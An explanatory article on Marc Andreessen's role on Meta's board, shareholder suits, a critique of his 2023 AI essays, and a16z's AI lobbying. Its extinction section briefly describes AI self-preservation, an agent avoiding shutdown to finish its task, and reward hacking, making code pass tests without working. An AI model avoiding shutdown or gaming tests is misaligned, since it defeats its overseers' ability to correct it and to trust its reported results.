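# Marc Andreessen on Meta's board and the case for accelerating AI

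## Who is Marc Andreessen, and how much power does the Meta board seat carry?

Marc Andreessen is an American software developer and venture capitalist, and a director of Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. As a student at the University of Illinois in the early 1990s, he co-wrote Mosaic, the browser that popularized the web. He then co-founded Netscape, which made the leading browser of the mid-1990s, and was briefly chief technology officer of America Online after it bought Netscape. In 1999 he co-founded the software firm Loudcloud, later renamed Opsware, and he chaired it until 2007. In 2009 he and Ben Horowitz founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), where he is still a general partner. He joined Facebook's board in June 2008. He also sits on the boards of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and the fleet-tracking company Samsara, according to Meta's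 *Proxy Statement* (2026), which the company sends shareholders before its annual meeting.

Andreessen is also one of the best-known advocates of building AI as fast as possible. He made that case in two essays in 2023, and a16z spends heavily to influence AI law. Meta is one of the few companies that train their own large AI models. How much a director's views on AI matter there depends on what the board seat allows.

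Much of the argument over Meta's AI concerns how the company releases its models. An AI model consists largely of a long list of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts in training until the model performs well. The developer of an open-weight model publishes those numbers, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Outsiders can use a closed model only through the developer's apps or programming interface, which lets the developer monitor use, change the model or cut off access. Publishing the weights does not by itself make a model fully open source, because the developer can still keep the training data and code private. Meta became known in AI for Llama, a family of open-weight models, and has since changed its release policy.

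### One vote in twelve

Meta's Class A shares, which trade on Nasdaq, carry one vote each, and its Class B shares carry ten. Mark Zuckerberg, the founder, chairman and chief executive, holds mostly Class B. Gerut (2026), in *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California*, puts his stake at about 13.4% of the company and 60.6% of the votes, enough to elect every director on his own. Class B shares convert to Class A when Zuckerberg sells them, and each new Class A share Meta issues dilutes his voting power. His share of the votes has still grown from 53.7% in 2013, because Meta spent years buying back Class A shares.

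Under Nasdaq's rules, this makes Meta a controlled company, meaning that one person or group holds most of the voting power. A controlled company does not need a majority of independent directors, or independent committees to set pay and choose nominees. Meta has chosen to have both, but could reverse that choice. Its board considers eleven of its twelve directors independent, all except Zuckerberg.

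The board has wide formal powers. Meta is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware law places a company's business under the direction of its board. Directors approve major transactions, judge the chief executive's performance and plan for a successor, and they must approve any change to the company's charter before shareholders can adopt it. A majority of them could refuse a request from Zuckerberg or, in principle, dismiss him as chief executive. But they serve one-year terms, and he can replace any of them at the next election, if not sooner. An individual director has one vote in twelve, access to the company's plans, and any influence he can gain through persuasion.

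A dispute in the autumn of 2026 over new non-voting shares gives a fair picture of the board's power. Zuckerberg wanted Meta to create these Class C shares so that he could sell some without loosening his control, partly to pay a wealth tax then before California's voters. Meta could also use them to raise money for its AI build-out. The board gave the negotiation to a special committee of three directors, Robert Kimmitt, Charles Songhurst and Tony Xu. *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* (Dina, 2026) describes the talks using a shareholder complaint that draws on Meta's own filing. Zuckerberg first asked for 20 new shares for every existing one, plus a pay package. The committee called this "excessive", and the final plan gave every holder one new share for each old one. Gerut reports that the committee's members discussed resigning at one point.

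So three directors did change the controlling shareholder's position, at least on price. But the plaintiffs in the shareholder suit say Zuckerberg "bullied" the committee, threatening to leave California and to block any new issue of voting shares. The shareholders' approval was a formality. Meta's *Information Statement* (2026) explains that seven holding companies on Zuckerberg's side, with about 56.1% of the votes between them, signed a written consent on October 20. The law required no other shareholder approval, and Meta held no meeting.

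Meta has since agreed not to issue the shares during the litigation. *Meta setzt die Ausgabe der C-Aktien während der Klagen aus* (Dobler, 2026) gives April 2027 as the trial date.

### The committees

Boards do much of their detailed work in committees, and Andreessen sits on one of Meta's three, the risk and strategy committee. Songhurst chairs it, and the other two members are the investor John Arnold and Dana White, who runs the Ultimate Fighting Championship. The committee meets with management to review the company's strategic priorities and specific initiatives in technology, product development, partnerships and new lines of business. It also advises the full board on how to balance growth against risk.

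Of the three committees, this one is closest to questions such as whether to publish a model's weights, although Meta does not list model releases among the committee's duties. Its power is limited, since it reviews and recommends while the board and management decide. Meta set it up only in June 2025, and it met twice that year, while the full board met eight times. In his letter to shareholders, Kimmitt, the lead independent director, describes AI strategy, including the development of frontier models, as the work of the whole board.

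A different group, the audit and privacy committee, is largely responsible for checking what Meta's AI products do. It oversees compliance in generative AI, cybersecurity and the well-being of young users, as well as the privacy programme Meta runs under a Federal Trade Commission order. It also reviews related-party transactions (deals between Meta and its own directors, executives, large shareholders or their families). Nancy Killefer, formerly of the consultancy McKinsey, chairs the committee. Peggy Alford, eBay's finance chief, and Arnold joined it in May 2026. It met five times in the second half of 2025. Andreessen sits on neither this committee nor the one that handles executive pay and has the sole authority to recommend new directors.

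His length of service may matter more than any of this. Andreessen has been on the board eleven years longer than any other director except Zuckerberg, so he has long known the man who makes the final decisions, and committee assignments don't reflect the value of that relationship.

### The vote of May 27, 2026

Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) records 4,766,747,193 votes for Andreessen and 201,929,893 withheld in the most recent election of directors, which means 95.9% were in favour.

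Most of Andreessen's votes came from Zuckerberg. The day after the filing, *Meta AGM Results* (2026), a post in a corporate governance newsletter, recalculated every result without Zuckerberg's votes, which it put at 3,418,879,127. Without them, Andreessen would have had 1,347,868,066 votes for and the same 201,929,893 withheld, or about 87% in favour. The calculation is hypothetical because it takes Zuckerberg's holding from the proxy statement, not from his ballot, and assumes that he backed every nominee and opposed every shareholder proposal.

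| Item | Actual votes in favour | Without Zuckerberg's votes |
|---|---|---|
| Charles Songhurst | 99.1% | 97% |
| Marc Andreessen | 95.9% | 87% |
| Mark Zuckerberg | 93.6% | 79.4% |
| Peggy Alford | 86.4% | 56.3% |
| John Elkann | 82.7% | 44.6% |
| Proposal on the dual-class share structure | 26.5% | 85.2% |

On these figures, Andreessen is fairly popular with outside shareholders, ranking sixth of the twelve nominees. But their votes could not have changed the result. Even if all of them had withheld support, Zuckerberg's votes alone would have given Andreessen about 69% of the total. John Elkann, who runs the investment company Exor, kept his seat even though most outside votes went against him. Outside shareholders also voted heavily for the proposal on Meta's dual-class structure, but it failed by a wide margin.

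Andreessen's place on the board does not appear to have changed since. The plaintiffs in the Class C suit accuse all 12 directors of approving unfair terms, and shareholders had elected 12 in May, so he was very probably among them in late October. If so, he also voted for the share plan, since Meta has described the board's approval as unanimous (Scott, 2026, *April Delaware Trial Will Decide Whether Meta Can Shield Zuckerberg's Voting Power*). In June he took his one notable new post, a seat on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon (Stanciuc, 2026, *Marc Andreessen joins the Pentagon's board, and the old line blurs*).

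### Independence and a16z's other interests

Meta's board classes Andreessen as an independent director, which under Nasdaq's rules means the board itself has decided that he has no relationship that would interfere with his independent judgment. This doesn't rule out business ties to Meta or a close relationship with Zuckerberg.

In 2025 Meta bought WaveForms AI, an AI speech startup in which a16z, the firm Andreessen co-founded and helps run, held equity. Meta's board considered the purchase along with the business dealings of six other directors, most of whose companies buy advertising from Meta, and concluded that none of these dealings interfered with any director's judgment.

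Outsiders have little information to test that conclusion, because Meta's account of it gives neither the price of WaveForms nor the size of a16z's stake. Meta also left the purchase off its list of related-party transactions. That list covers deals above $120,000 in which a director has a direct or indirect material interest, and it includes about $2.3 billion in payments to the chipmaker Broadcom, whose chief executive was then a Meta director. The price of WaveForms was almost certainly above $120,000, so Meta probably omitted the purchase because it did not consider Andreessen's interest material. It may well have been right, if a16z's stake or Andreessen's own share of the proceeds was small.

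A larger conflict comes from a16z's other investments. The firm has invested in OpenAI, in Elon Musk's xAI and in the French developer Mistral, whose December 2023 funding round it led. In 2025 it led the first round of Thinking Machines Lab, the startup of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. All of these companies compete with Meta for researchers, customers or both. Andreessen hears about Meta's AI plans on the risk and strategy committee, and as a general partner of a16z he stands to gain if these competitors do well. In its published reasons for finding him independent, the board discusses dealings between Meta and its directors' companies but does not mention stakes in competitors.

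It is hard to infer a motive from this portfolio, though, because a16z could gain or lose financially when Meta publishes its models' weights. The firm has invested in startups that benefit from building products on free models, but also in laboratories that sell access to closed models and have to compete with Meta's free ones.

*The DOJ is investigating Andreessen Horowitz over competing board seats* (Stan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of August 17, 2026, that the US Justice Department had spent nearly a year looking into whether a16z's partners improperly sit on the boards of rival AI companies. Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, who also said the department had reached no decision and might take no action.

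The antitrust law in question, Section 8 of the Clayton Act of 1914, bars a person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations at the same time. This arrangement is known as an interlocking directorate, and the worry is that a shared director makes it easy for rivals to coordinate. The inquiry centres on Databricks and Fivetran, which both sell software for handling large volumes of data. Horowitz sits on the board of Databricks, and Martin Casado, another a16z partner, sits on Fivetran's. Because each man holds only one of these seats, a case would presumably depend on treating a16z itself as the "person" who holds both.

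The inquiry centres on two companies other than Meta, but the same theory could apply to Andreessen's seat if another a16z partner were a director of one of Meta's competitors. Owning shares in a competitor would not be enough, because Section 8 concerns only directors and officers.

### Two shareholder suits

Shareholders have twice sued Meta's directors in cases that tested how independent Andreessen is in practice. One case grew out of a forerunner of the Class C plan. In August 2015, according to StudyBuddy Pro's *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg*, a summary for law students, Zuckerberg formally proposed that Facebook issue non-voting shares so that he could sell much of his stock to fund a philanthropic pledge he and his wife had made, while keeping control of the company. The board appointed Andreessen and two other independent directors to a special committee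 to evaluate the proposal and negotiate for the other shareholders.

His conduct on the committee is the most specific evidence on the public record of how he has used his position. While the committee was deliberating, Andreessen sent Zuckerberg text messages that CaseBriefsCo's *United Food And Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg*, another student brief, describes as "facially dubious back-channel communications". During one meeting he coached Zuckerberg, the other side in the negotiation, with live updates on which arguments were working and which were not. The committee asked for only small concessions, and when Zuckerberg announced his plans in public before it had decided, it did not use the announcement to extract more.

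These facts come from a case that never reached trial, and at the pleading stage a Delaware court accepts a plaintiff's well-pleaded allegations as true without testing them. The facts also concern share structure, and they are evidence that Andreessen communicated privately with Zuckerberg to help him, but not that he changed Zuckerberg's mind about anything, including AI.

In 2016, Facebook's board approved a plan that, according to Justia's *United Food & Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg*, would have moved two-thirds of the company's economic value into non-voting stock. Shareholders adopted it, with Zuckerberg casting the deciding votes. Shareholders sued, and the board withdrew the plan. A pension fund then sued Zuckerberg, Andreessen and four other current or former directors to recover what the affair had cost the company.

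That suit failed on a procedural point. It was a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf. The board normally decides whether to sue, so the shareholder must first ask the directors to bring the case, or show in detail that asking would be futile because too many of them could not judge the request fairly. The fund had not asked, and the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, dismissed the case because the fund had not shown futility either. In September 2021 the state's Supreme Court unanimously agreed and set a stricter three-part test for such claims, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2021). Neither court decided whether Andreessen's messages had breached his duties.

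When Zuckerberg returned with the Class C plan ten years later, Andreessen was not on the committee that negotiated it. The plaintiffs nevertheless dispute its members' independence. Xu had disclosed a personal friendship with Zuckerberg but said it would not impair his judgment.

In the other suit, shareholders accused current and former directors of failing to oversee how Facebook handled its users' personal data. The case went to trial in Delaware in July 2025. Andreessen, Zuckerberg, former chief operating officer Sheryl Sandberg and investor Peter Thiel were expected to testify during the eight-day trial, but the case settled almost as soon as the trial began. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Deal Cuts Short Landmark Test of Corporate Oversight Law* quotes Charles Elson, a retired University of Delaware law professor, on why defendants settle at such a moment: "No one likes to be a guinea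 pig for everyone else." The court never ruled on whether the directors had done their job, and the public lost a rare chance to hear them describe under oath how Meta's board deals with its controlling shareholder.

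## What do Andreessen's 2023 essays argue about AI, and do the arguments hold?

Andreessen made his case for AI in two essays, *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), published on June 6, and *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), published on October 16. In the first, which is about 7,000 words long, he discusses five fears about AI and rejects four of them. He told the technology writer Ben Thompson that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington", as Shin (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*.

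Andreessen begins with AI's benefits. He says that human intelligence improves nearly every outcome in life, from health to income, and that it produced the science and industry behind modern living standards. By adding to that intelligence, he argues, AI can improve all those outcomes further. He foresees an "infinitely patient" tutor for every child, similar assistants for scientists and leaders, and much faster economic growth. Alan Jacobs, a humanities scholar who annotated a copy of the essay, objects that intelligence has also produced instruments of destruction, and that a tool for augmenting intelligence would augment its destructive uses too. Whether this objection matters depends on how well Andreessen deals with the five risks.

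### Extinction

Andreessen calls the fear that AI will decide to kill everyone a "category error". He argues that AI lacks the drive to survive and compete that evolution gave animals. He describes it as mathematics and code that people build, own and control. In his view, AI has no goals because it is not alive, and it will not come alive any more than a toaster will.

But something can pursue a goal without being alive. A chess program chooses moves that lead towards checkmate and will give up its queen to get there. Developers train AI agents by rewarding certain results, and the agents then tend to act in ways that produce those results, whether or not they "want" anything. The danger doesn't depend on an evolved survival instinct either. An agent that plans well enough has a reason to avoid being switched off, whatever its task, because it can't finish the task once it is off.

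The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued against the idea that human ownership guarantees control. He wrote that AI might be more powerful than any human, and that the people who built the Chernobyl nuclear plant had not wanted a meltdown.

Researchers have documented part of this problem in practice. In reward hacking, an AI system scores well on a task through a shortcut that defeats the task's purpose, for example by making a program pass its tests without making it work. This is good evidence that software can pursue a result in ways its owners did not intend, but not that AI will cause extinction. Cheating on an assigned task is very different from acting against humanity, and a system that finds a shortcut need not have any lasting aim.

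Andreessen also calls the fear unscientific. He asks what the testable hypothesis is and how anyone would know that the danger was getting close. Those are fair questions, and many of the loudest warnings in 2023 did not answer them. Researchers can, however, test several steps in the argument, such as whether models acquire unintended goals, hide them or resist correction. Nobody can safely test the final step, but that is also true of nuclear war and of Andreessen's own confidence that AI will stay under control.

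Much of the rest of his answer is about motives. He suggests that some AI scientists confess guilt to claim credit for the importance of their work, that safety researchers "are paid to be doomers", and that concern about AI risk has become an apocalyptic cult. Jacobs, who sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, complains that Andreessen promised to judge the argument on its merits and then "just called names". Andreessen's description gets some support from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, using language reminiscent of religion. Amodei adds that many other people had thought soberly about the risks for years, and he takes the risks seriously himself.

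### Harmful output and the "front row seat"

The second fear is that AI will damage society by generating hate speech and misinformation. Andreessen treats "AI alignment" as the name for this concern, asks whose values the AI is supposed to align with, and concludes that alignment is social media censorship moved to a new technology. He says he had a "front row seat" to the fights over moderation. He had been on Facebook's board for 15 years, though he doesn't name the company in that passage.

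He concludes from those fights that every platform will have some restrictions, because every country bans some content. But he also concludes that once a system for restricting speech exists, government agencies and activists will keep demanding that it cover more. He expects AI to become "the control layer for everything in the world", so he thinks the power to decide what it may output will matter far more than the power to delete posts.

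The worry about concentrated power is reasonable, since a few companies decide what the most widely used models will refuse, but equating alignment with censorship is a mistake. In AI research, alignment means getting a system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. People worried about extinction used the word this way years before Andreessen wrote that it had replaced "AI safety" as a label for social harms. The infinitely patient AI tutor he imagines would itself have to be aligned. Developers can use the same training methods to impose political speech codes or to stop a model from deceiving a child. Jacobs invokes the maxim that the abuse of a thing is no argument against its use, without which "we could have no laws at all".

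### Jobs and inequality

Andreessen's argument about jobs comes from standard economics. He says machines lower production costs and prices, which leaves buyers with money to spend on other things, and this new demand creates jobs. He rejects the lump-of-labour fallacy, the belief that the economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that any task a machine takes over is lost to people. He also argues that technology raises wages by making workers more productive, because employers compete for workers and pay them roughly their marginal productivity, the amount that one more worker adds to output. The *Manifesto* adds comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by leaving some tasks to others, because each task takes time away from another.

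This reasoning helps explain why centuries of mechanization did not end employment. But it assumes that some tasks will still be worth paying people to do. If one translator checking machine drafts can do the work of ten, total output may rise while hiring a tenth translator adds almost nothing. Comparative advantage implies that people will still have something to trade, but it doesn't determine their wages, which could be very low if AI systems become cheap and plentiful.

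Andreessen considers an extreme case in which machines replace all existing human labour. He argues that prices would fall almost to zero, demand would explode, and entrepreneurs would hire "as many people and AI as they could". If AI took those jobs too, the cycle would repeat and lead to a "material utopia". He does not explain why entrepreneurs would hire people when AI could do the new work too. Even if goods were cheap, people without wages would need some other income to buy them. Yet in the *Manifesto* he rejects a universal basic income because it would turn people into "zoo animals".

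Andreessen also argues from history that warnings about outsourcing in the 2000s and automation in the 2010s proved wrong, and that by late 2019 the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever. That record is evidence against predictions of imminent mass unemployment, but it does not show what would happen if AI could do nearly everything. Jacobs also asks whether the new jobs will be as satisfying as the ones they replace.

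On inequality, he argues that the owner of a technology earns most by selling it to as many people as possible. Tesla used the profits from an expensive sports car to build cheaper cars, and by 2023 Microsoft and Google were offering chatbots free. This is a good reason to expect wide access to AI, but it doesn't show that the income from AI will be widely shared. In Andreessen's own account of Tesla, its cars became more affordable and Elon Musk became the richest man in the world.

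In the *Manifesto*, Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus for the claim that creators of technology capture about 2% of its economic value, while the other 98% goes to society. He reports the estimate correctly. *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, puts innovators' share at 2.2% for American businesses outside farming over the postwar period. Innovators capture about 7% of the gain at first, and their share then shrinks. Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, again found that innovators keep only a tiny fraction.

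Andreessen concludes more from the estimate than it supports. It is a historical average, and the share for AI could be higher if a few companies keep their lead. It does not show how the remaining 98% divides between rich and poor, or between employers and workers. It also comes from productivity data, which leave out harms without a market price, such as pollution. Even a small share can be a large sum, since 2.2% of $10 trillion is $220 billion.

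### Misuse

Andreessen accepts the fifth risk, that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm. He thinks a ban would be futile, because AI is "math and code" that anyone can learn, and stopping its spread would take a totalitarian state. He proposes instead to enforce existing laws, such as those against hacking and bioweapons, and to use AI for defence.

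Andreessen's argument against a total ban is strong, but it doesn't cover less restrictive measures, such as testing a powerful model before its release. Training a leading model also takes huge data centres, which are much easier to regulate than knowledge of mathematics.

Existing law works best against people the police can reach. It does little to deter a hostile government or the hackers it protects, and Andreessen himself counts hostile governments among the likely abusers of AI.

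His case for defence is stronger, because an AI system that can find a software flaw for an attacker can also find it for the people who maintain the software. He also proposes countering fake videos with cryptographic signatures that let people prove who they are and which recordings are real. But finding a software flaw does not fix it, and an attacker needs only one that nobody has fixed yet. Defence may be even harder in biology, because a vaccine takes far longer to distribute than a software patch, and prosecuting the culprit does not stop an epidemic.

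### China and the closing plan

After the five fears, Andreessen adds what he calls the greatest risk, that China will dominate AI globally. He says China's leaders see AI as a way to control their population and intend to export that model. He answers with "We win, they lose," a line from Ronald Reagan's Cold War strategy.

Andreessen also says the China argument is effective in politics. He told Fortune (2023) that AI policy conversations in Washington start out hostile to technology companies but become "completely different" once China comes up, because officials then want those companies to succeed.

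A race with China is a reason to care who leads in AI, but it doesn't make an unsafe system safe. Patel argued that if China developed AI first, much of the harm would come from its likely neglect of alignment. On that view, the West would have to get alignment right too. But China may not neglect alignment, since an authoritarian government has strong reasons to want AI it can control.

The essay closes with a five-part plan:

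- Big AI companies should build as fast and aggressively as they can, but without government protection from competition.
- Startups should have the same freedom, with neither government help nor protected incumbents in their way.
- Open-source AI should spread freely, with "no regulatory barriers to open source whatsoever".
- Governments and companies should work together to use AI for defence, and against problems such as disease and malnutrition.
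- The private sector, scientists and governments should together make Western AI dominant worldwide, eventually inside China too.

Andreessen says open source would benefit students and make AI available regardless of income. He does not explain how unrestricted release fits with his goal of beating China, whose companies can download an open-weight model as easily as anyone else.

### Baptists and bootleggers

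Before discussing the risks of AI, Andreessen offers a theory about who warns of them. He uses an economists' label, "Baptists and bootleggers", for a coalition of sincere reformers and people who profit from the same restriction. During Prohibition, devout Christians wanted to ban alcohol for moral reasons, and bootleggers made money selling it illegally. In his account of AI, the Baptists sincerely believe that it could be catastrophic, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would gain if regulation shielded their companies from startups and open source. He says the bootleggers usually win, and gives the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 as an example. Congress passed it to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", and the same banks are now much larger.

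Regulatory capture is a real danger, and his suspicion had some basis. Three weeks before the essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had proposed to the US Senate that the government license powerful AI models, which a large company can bear more easily than a startup. But a rule that benefits an incumbent can still be a good one. Andreessen concedes that identifying motives is not enough, but only after saying that anyone paid to "foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger. One of the links he offers as support leads to a Stanford project that, Jacobs notes, found many benefits as well as causes for concern.

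Andreessen is not strictly a "bootlegger", because bootleggers profit from restrictions and most AI investors would profit from their absence. But his reason for distrusting paid researchers also applies to him, since his investments could bias his reassurances just as their salaries could bias their warnings. He ends the essay by promising that he and his firm will back as many AI engineers as they can. Jacobs points out that Andreessen never examines his own motives, although he becomes richer if AI succeeds. Through its stake in OpenAI, a16z could profit even from the kind of cartel he warns against.

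Thompson said in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI and How You Change the World* that venture capitalists tend to "talk one's book", or promote their own investments. Andreessen joked that Thompson's other guests were "pure as the driven snow", and said he tries not to bring up specific companies. He also said that people who invest in companies or sit on their boards face consequences for what they say, and that he has to choose moments when his views are "palatable for the people who rely on me". His essays may therefore leave out some of what he thinks.

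However, a financial interest does not determine what someone concludes. Point Nine, another venture firm that invests in AI, replied to Andreessen in *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*. It agrees with everything he says about AI's benefits but disputes what he goes on to argue.

### What the manifesto adds

The *Manifesto* extends Andreessen's defence of AI into a general philosophy of growth. He argues that growth comes only from population, natural resources and technology. Since populations are shrinking in developed societies and resources are limited, he concludes that lasting growth has to come from technology. Markets turn inventions into lower prices and new demand, which support more invention. He wants to keep this cycle going through accelerationism, "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development".

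Andreessen takes his name for the cycle, the "techno-capital machine", from Nick Land, a British philosopher and early theorist of accelerationism. Land described capitalism and technology as a single process that escapes human control and leaves humanity behind. Andreessen keeps the self-reinforcing process but insists that it "works for us". His claim that markets serve human wants partly supports that optimism, but it does not answer Land's point that the process might stop depending on people. He lists Land among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism, along with the online persona @BasedBeffJezos, a founder of the effective accelerationism movement.

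In the *Manifesto*, Andreessen also makes the stronger moral claim that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". Delaying a useful medical technology can indeed cause deaths, but these have to be weighed against any deaths that haste would cause. They are a decisive argument for speed only if the risks are small, which is the point in dispute. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, asks about the lives AI could end, and whether anyone is seriously calling for slower AI in medicine.

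Near the end of the second essay, Andreessen lists enemies, which he says are bad ideas and not bad people. He says a six-decade "demoralization campaign" has attacked technology under names that include "existential risk", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management". This goes further than the first essay, in which he accepted misuse as a real risk and proposed ways to manage it. Although the list includes risk management, Andreessen has since joined Meta's risk and strategy committee.

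Meyer shares the hope for abundance but says Andreessen "lays waste to everything between his own extreme position" and the opposite extreme. Meyer thinks ethics and risk management can help a society choose its route to progress. By contrast, *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, from Faster, Please!, said its writer had yet to find a word in the essay to disagree with.

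### Andreessen's later statements

In Aarthi and Sriram's podcast episode *EP 50*, Andreessen responded to critics of the first essay. The episode covered out-of-control AI and the thought experiment of an AI that turns everything into paperclips. After the second essay, he and his co-founder, Ben Horowitz, took listeners' questions in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023).

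Andreessen has not publicly backed away from the main argument. In Andreessen and Ellis's *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (2025), he still said AI is best understood as code, and he compared the debate over it to earlier debates about nuclear power. a16z reissued the *Manifesto* podcast on January 1, 2026, and four days later reissued *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), with a summary that still describes fears of existential catastrophe as misplaced.

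His emphasis has shifted somewhat on how fast AI will change things. The first essay predicted that AI would accelerate "very quickly from here – if we let it". By April 2026, according to a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), he thought that utopians and doomers were both "too optimistic about the pace of change", because the real world, with its eight billion people, is messy. If he is right, workers will have more time to adjust, but the question remains of what happens once AI can do most of their jobs.

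In June 2026 Andreessen spoke at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Andreessen and Girishankar's *Beyond P(doom)* (2026) summarizes him as saying that AI's largest economic effects were still to come and that many of the biggest obstacles were institutional. He had made a similar complaint in 2023 about regulation in housing, education and health care. By 2026 he had an official channel for it, since CSIS introduced him as a member of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.

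## What has Andreessen Horowitz done to shape AI law?

In his 2023 essays, Andreessen argued that governments should leave AI developers largely alone. His firm, a16z, has since drawn up a legislative programme based on that view, lobbied for it in Sacramento and Washington, and helped pay for a national election campaign to promote it. The firm got some of what it wanted, but usually alongside larger companies and politicians who wanted the same thing.

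### The Little Tech agenda

The firm's founders set out their political strategy in July 2024 in *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024). They call technology startups "Little Tech" and say that bad government policy is the greatest threat to them. Their main worry is regulatory capture, which Andreessen had already warned about in 2023. They promise to back politicians who support startups and oppose those who don't, "regardless of party and regardless of their positions on other issues".

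The firm's central principle on AI is that governments should punish harmful uses and leave the development of models alone. Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, compares AI to computers in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025). No single law governs how companies build computers, but a person who uses one to commit a crime is liable. Computers are an example that suits his argument. Governments do set design rules for cars, aircraft and medicines, because punishing someone after a disaster is a poor substitute for preventing it.

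The firm made its fullest federal proposal in late 2025, in a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*. Congress would write the rules for building models, and states would keep enforcing their criminal, consumer and civil rights laws against people who use AI to do harm. Developers of powerful base models would have to disclose basic facts:

- who built the model
- when they released it, and the period its training data covers
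- its intended uses, and the kinds of input and output it handles
- the languages it supports
- its licence or terms of service

Nobody would have to reveal trade secrets or weights. a16z also suggests that a federal office test models for dangerous capabilities, including the ability to evade human control, a risk Andreessen dismissed in his first essay.

But the disclosure list doesn't include safety tests or accidents. A California law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 goes further by making developers of highly advanced models publish safety reports, according to The Daily Upside. Congress would probably displace that law if it took over the regulation of model development, as a16z proposes.

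The firm opposes heavier rules mainly on the grounds that they hurt startups. In a16z's *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*, a podcast from 2026, Perault describes mandatory audits and impact assessments as "paperwork proposals" that burden startups and bring few benefits. Collin McCune, who runs the firm's government affairs, warns that if the ten largest AI labs write the tests and a regulator approves them, the labs can shut everyone else out. That could well happen, but lawmakers could avoid it by having a public body write the tests, much as a16z suggests for national security, or by exempting small developers.

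Open source is part of the same argument, because a rule that discourages a large company from publishing model weights also affects startups that build on its models, even if the rule does not cover those startups. *The Little Tech Agenda for AI* lists keeping open source open among a16z's aims.

### California's SB 1047

The open-source argument mattered most in 2024, when California's legislature passed SB 1047. The bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them if a model caused a catastrophe.

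a16z campaigned against the bill. It argued that the thresholds were arbitrary and might later catch startups, and that developers would stop releasing weights if they could be liable for what strangers did with them. Wiener replied that the bill applied only to the largest developers, and accused a16z of making inaccurate and inflammatory statements about it. He was right about whom the bill regulated directly. The effect on open-weight models was harder to predict, and it mattered to Meta, which would have been one of the regulated companies.

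Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, as a16z had wanted, but Meta, Google, OpenAI and several Democratic members of Congress had also opposed the bill. His reasons only partly matched the firm's. He objected that the bill took no account of whether a model was used in a risky setting, which is close to a16z's principle. He also objected that it covered only the largest models when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, but a16z is unlikely to have welcomed a law that covered smaller developers.

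### Backing Trump

In July 2024 Andreessen and Horowitz explained on a podcast why they were supporting Donald Trump for president. They criticized the Biden administration's policies on AI, cryptocurrency and antitrust, and complained that Biden would not meet them. *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (Masnick, 2026) quotes the episode at length. The two men described a three-hour dinner with Trump at his New Jersey golf club. Andreessen read out a campaign promise to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and said they had "confirmed" the policy with Trump in person.

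Trump repealed the order on his first day back in office, but he had already promised to do so in December 2023, before the dinner.

The White House did become friendly to the firm. Sriram Krishnan, a former a16z partner, became a White House adviser on AI. In the 2026 podcast, McCune calls him "our former colleague" and credits him, David Sacks (a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI) and other officials for the administration's AI policy.

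### The fight over state laws

a16z wants preemption, the displacement of state laws by federal law, for the rules on developing models. It argues that a startup has to take engineers off its product every time a state passes a new law, and that a patchwork of such laws would burden large platforms but could "cripple Little Tech", as a16z puts it. The patchwork is real, at least in number. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that represents many large technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law.

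Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into their budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on July 1, 2025. A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed that autumn. Members of both parties opposed the moratorium. The Daily Upside reports that nearly 300 state lawmakers signed a South Carolina Republican's letter against such efforts, and that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, insisted on his state's right to protect consumers. The opponents had a stronger case because Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law to replace the state ones.

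Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on December 11, 2025 that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. A president cannot repeal state laws, so the order pressured states but did not preempt their laws.

Johnston (2026) writes in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* that the firm "successfully pushed for" the order. The firm wanted federal action against state laws and had a former partner in the White House. But this doesn't show that Trump would have acted differently without the firm, since much of the industry wanted the same thing.

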